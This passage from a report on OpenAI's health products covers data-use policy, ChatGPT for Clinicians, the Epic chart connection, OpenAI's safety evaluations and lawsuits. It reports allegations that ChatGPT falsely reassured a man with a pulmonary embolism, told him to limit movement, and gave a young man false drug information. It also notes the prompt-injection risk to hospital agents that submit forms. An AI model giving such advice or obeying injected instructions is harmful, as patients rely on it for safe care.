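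OpenAI has a fair argument for wanting this material, because tests with invented patients are a poor substitute for real questions about real, incomplete records, and a model that learns from them could give safer advice. But people connected their records in July under a promise that did not depend on their settings. In its notice, OpenAI says only that it "may" send an email or notification about material changes.

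OpenAI's position on advertising is less clear. In July it ruled out using conversations that used health data to target ads. In the November rules, it repeats this promise for synced records but not for conversations. The documents that govern Health therefore no longer rule out using these conversations for ads, though this doesn't show that OpenAI does so.

Some of the old separation remains. Conversations from the January version stay in a project whose memories can't be used in other chats, and users can create a similar project for new health questions. In October, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which don't appear in the ordinary history and open with a PIN or the device's lock. Locking a health conversation makes it harder to find for someone holding the user's unlocked phone, but doesn't affect whether OpenAI can train on it.

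Health also no longer appears to be for adults only. The July announcement limited it to people aged 18 and over, but the later help pages drop that condition and explain how parents can turn Health off for a teenager's linked account. Turning it off deletes the synced data but not the teenager's existing chats.

### Doctors and hospitals get access to charts

In April OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for tasks such as documentation and medical research. It was free for verified physicians, according to Pennic's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians* reported that OpenAI published its policy paper on AI in healthcare at the same time.

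Doctors couldn't use OpenAI's January hospital workspace unless their employer had bought it. They could keep using personal accounts, a habit OpenAI had said it wanted to end. ChatGPT for Clinicians gives them a version that OpenAI says supports HIPAA compliance, but they may choose it before their hospital has tested it.

In September, OpenAI made a bigger change for hospitals by connecting ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic's record system. *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how a doctor can ask what has changed in a patient's medications or which problems remain unresolved, and how ChatGPT can point to the evidence in the chart. Some hospitals can also use it inside Epic's software.

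According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the read-only connection can't place orders or message patients, and a doctor can see only the charts she already has permission to open.

Epic, which seemed keen not to look like a partner, pointed out on X that OpenAI had built the connection with freely available FHIR interfaces. Anyone with a hospital's permission could presumably do the same, so the connection gives OpenAI little lasting advantage over Anthropic or a start-up.

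OpenAI also added nine public data sources, including PubMed and Medicare's coverage rules. Anthropic had offered both in January, so by September the two companies' hospital products had become much more alike.

Before the release, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers in 27 kinds of clinical work and judged 99.1% of them safe on average across 4,363 ratings. The lowest score was 97.9%, for reviewing a patient's medication history and drug safety, the area where a mistake can do harm fastest. That is about six unsafe answers in 284 tasks. At that rate, a doctor who asks about 20 patients a day could expect an unsafe answer roughly every two or three days, if her questions were like those in the test.

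A separate test covered answers from five of the public sources. Of the answers about Medicare coverage, 93.2% had "good" or better accuracy. About one in 15 fell short, which is a high rate if a hospital uses the answers to decide whether to appeal denials.

These were OpenAI's own evaluations. Reviewers can also spot a wrong dose in a summary more easily than an omitted allergy, unless they read the whole chart.

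UCSF Health, one of the hospital groups OpenAI named in January, was a pilot partner for the record connection. Its chief executive, Suresh Gunasekaran, said the technology had "the potential" to save time and that frontline teams were helping to validate it. His statement was more cautious than most launch quotes but included no results.

On 16 November OpenAI went further with computer-use agents, which operate other software as a person would. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* advertises them as working "across healthcare software to get real work done". In January OpenAI had switched off ChatGPT's agent by default for hospitals because of prompt injection. Such an attack could do more damage if the agent can submit forms as well as read them. Hospitals would be wise to limit what an agent can change until they have tested it on their own systems.

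### Scott Winters sues OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court on 22 July. Hansen reports in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* that Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center and an institute at Temple University joined Winters in bringing the case.

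In July 2025 Winters told ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about dizziness and tenderness in his groin. He alleges that it said the pain was unlikely to be dangerous and told him to stay at home and limit his movement. Benzinga (2026) reported that he was in hospital the next day with a massive pulmonary embolism. In this condition a blood clot, often from a leg, blocks an artery in the lungs. The lawsuit says his doctors linked the clot to his immobility.

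Winters accuses OpenAI of negligence and of the "unauthorized practice of medicine", according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026). He wants damages and has asked the court to stop ChatGPT Health from operating until independent evaluators find it safe.

The complaint alleges that staying still, as advised, caused the clot and that false reassurance delayed his care. The delay looks easier to prove, unless he had been resting for some time before that day. A clot that large would probably not form in a single day, but a warning to seek care could still have got him to hospital sooner.

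Winters's request to stop ChatGPT Health is harder to support, because the product didn't exist in July 2025 and he used the ordinary chatbot with an older model. His lawyers can argue that the risk is the same, since Health also answers questions about symptoms. But they would need evidence about the newer product, which his own case can't provide.

The claim about practising medicine could have the widest effect. If a court accepted it, a disclaimer about diagnosis might do little to protect a company whose chatbot assesses symptoms as a doctor would. The same reasoning could then apply to Claude, Copilot and Amazon's assistant. The court could instead find that licensing laws apply only to people and decide the case on negligence alone.

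At the July briefing, OpenAI's health product chief, Ashley Alexander, responded to a question about the lawsuit by saying that many people lack timely care and that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the matter. She didn't address what ChatGPT had allegedly told the patient in the case.

She also said that OpenAI's latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when it was needed, and avoided unnecessary referrals 99% of the time. Suppose 100,000 people describe worrying symptoms and 5,000 of them need an emergency department. At 99% on both measures, ChatGPT would fail to send 50 of those 5,000 and would send 950 of the others unnecessarily.

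That would be very good performance, but how much it means depends on which cases OpenAI chose. In the February test, ChatGPT Health got every textbook emergency right but missed most of the asthma attacks. A test made up largely of obvious strokes would produce a high score without showing how the model handles less obvious cases, such as a patient with a sore groin and some dizziness.

In May, before Winters' case, a family sued OpenAI over their son Sam's fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had given him false information about drugs and ignored the growing danger he was in. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on "an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. On 1 June Florida also sued OpenAI, mainly over its marketing. The state alleges that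 OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

A case filed in July 2026 is unlikely to have reached trial by December, so Winters' claims remain allegations. By the time a court hears them, OpenAI will be able to say that the model has changed, as it said in the overdose case. Chatbot companies will be able to say the same in almost any lawsuit over a chatbot's advice. In October, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's ordinary chats to GPT-6, less than three months after Alexander cited the GPT-5 models' scores.
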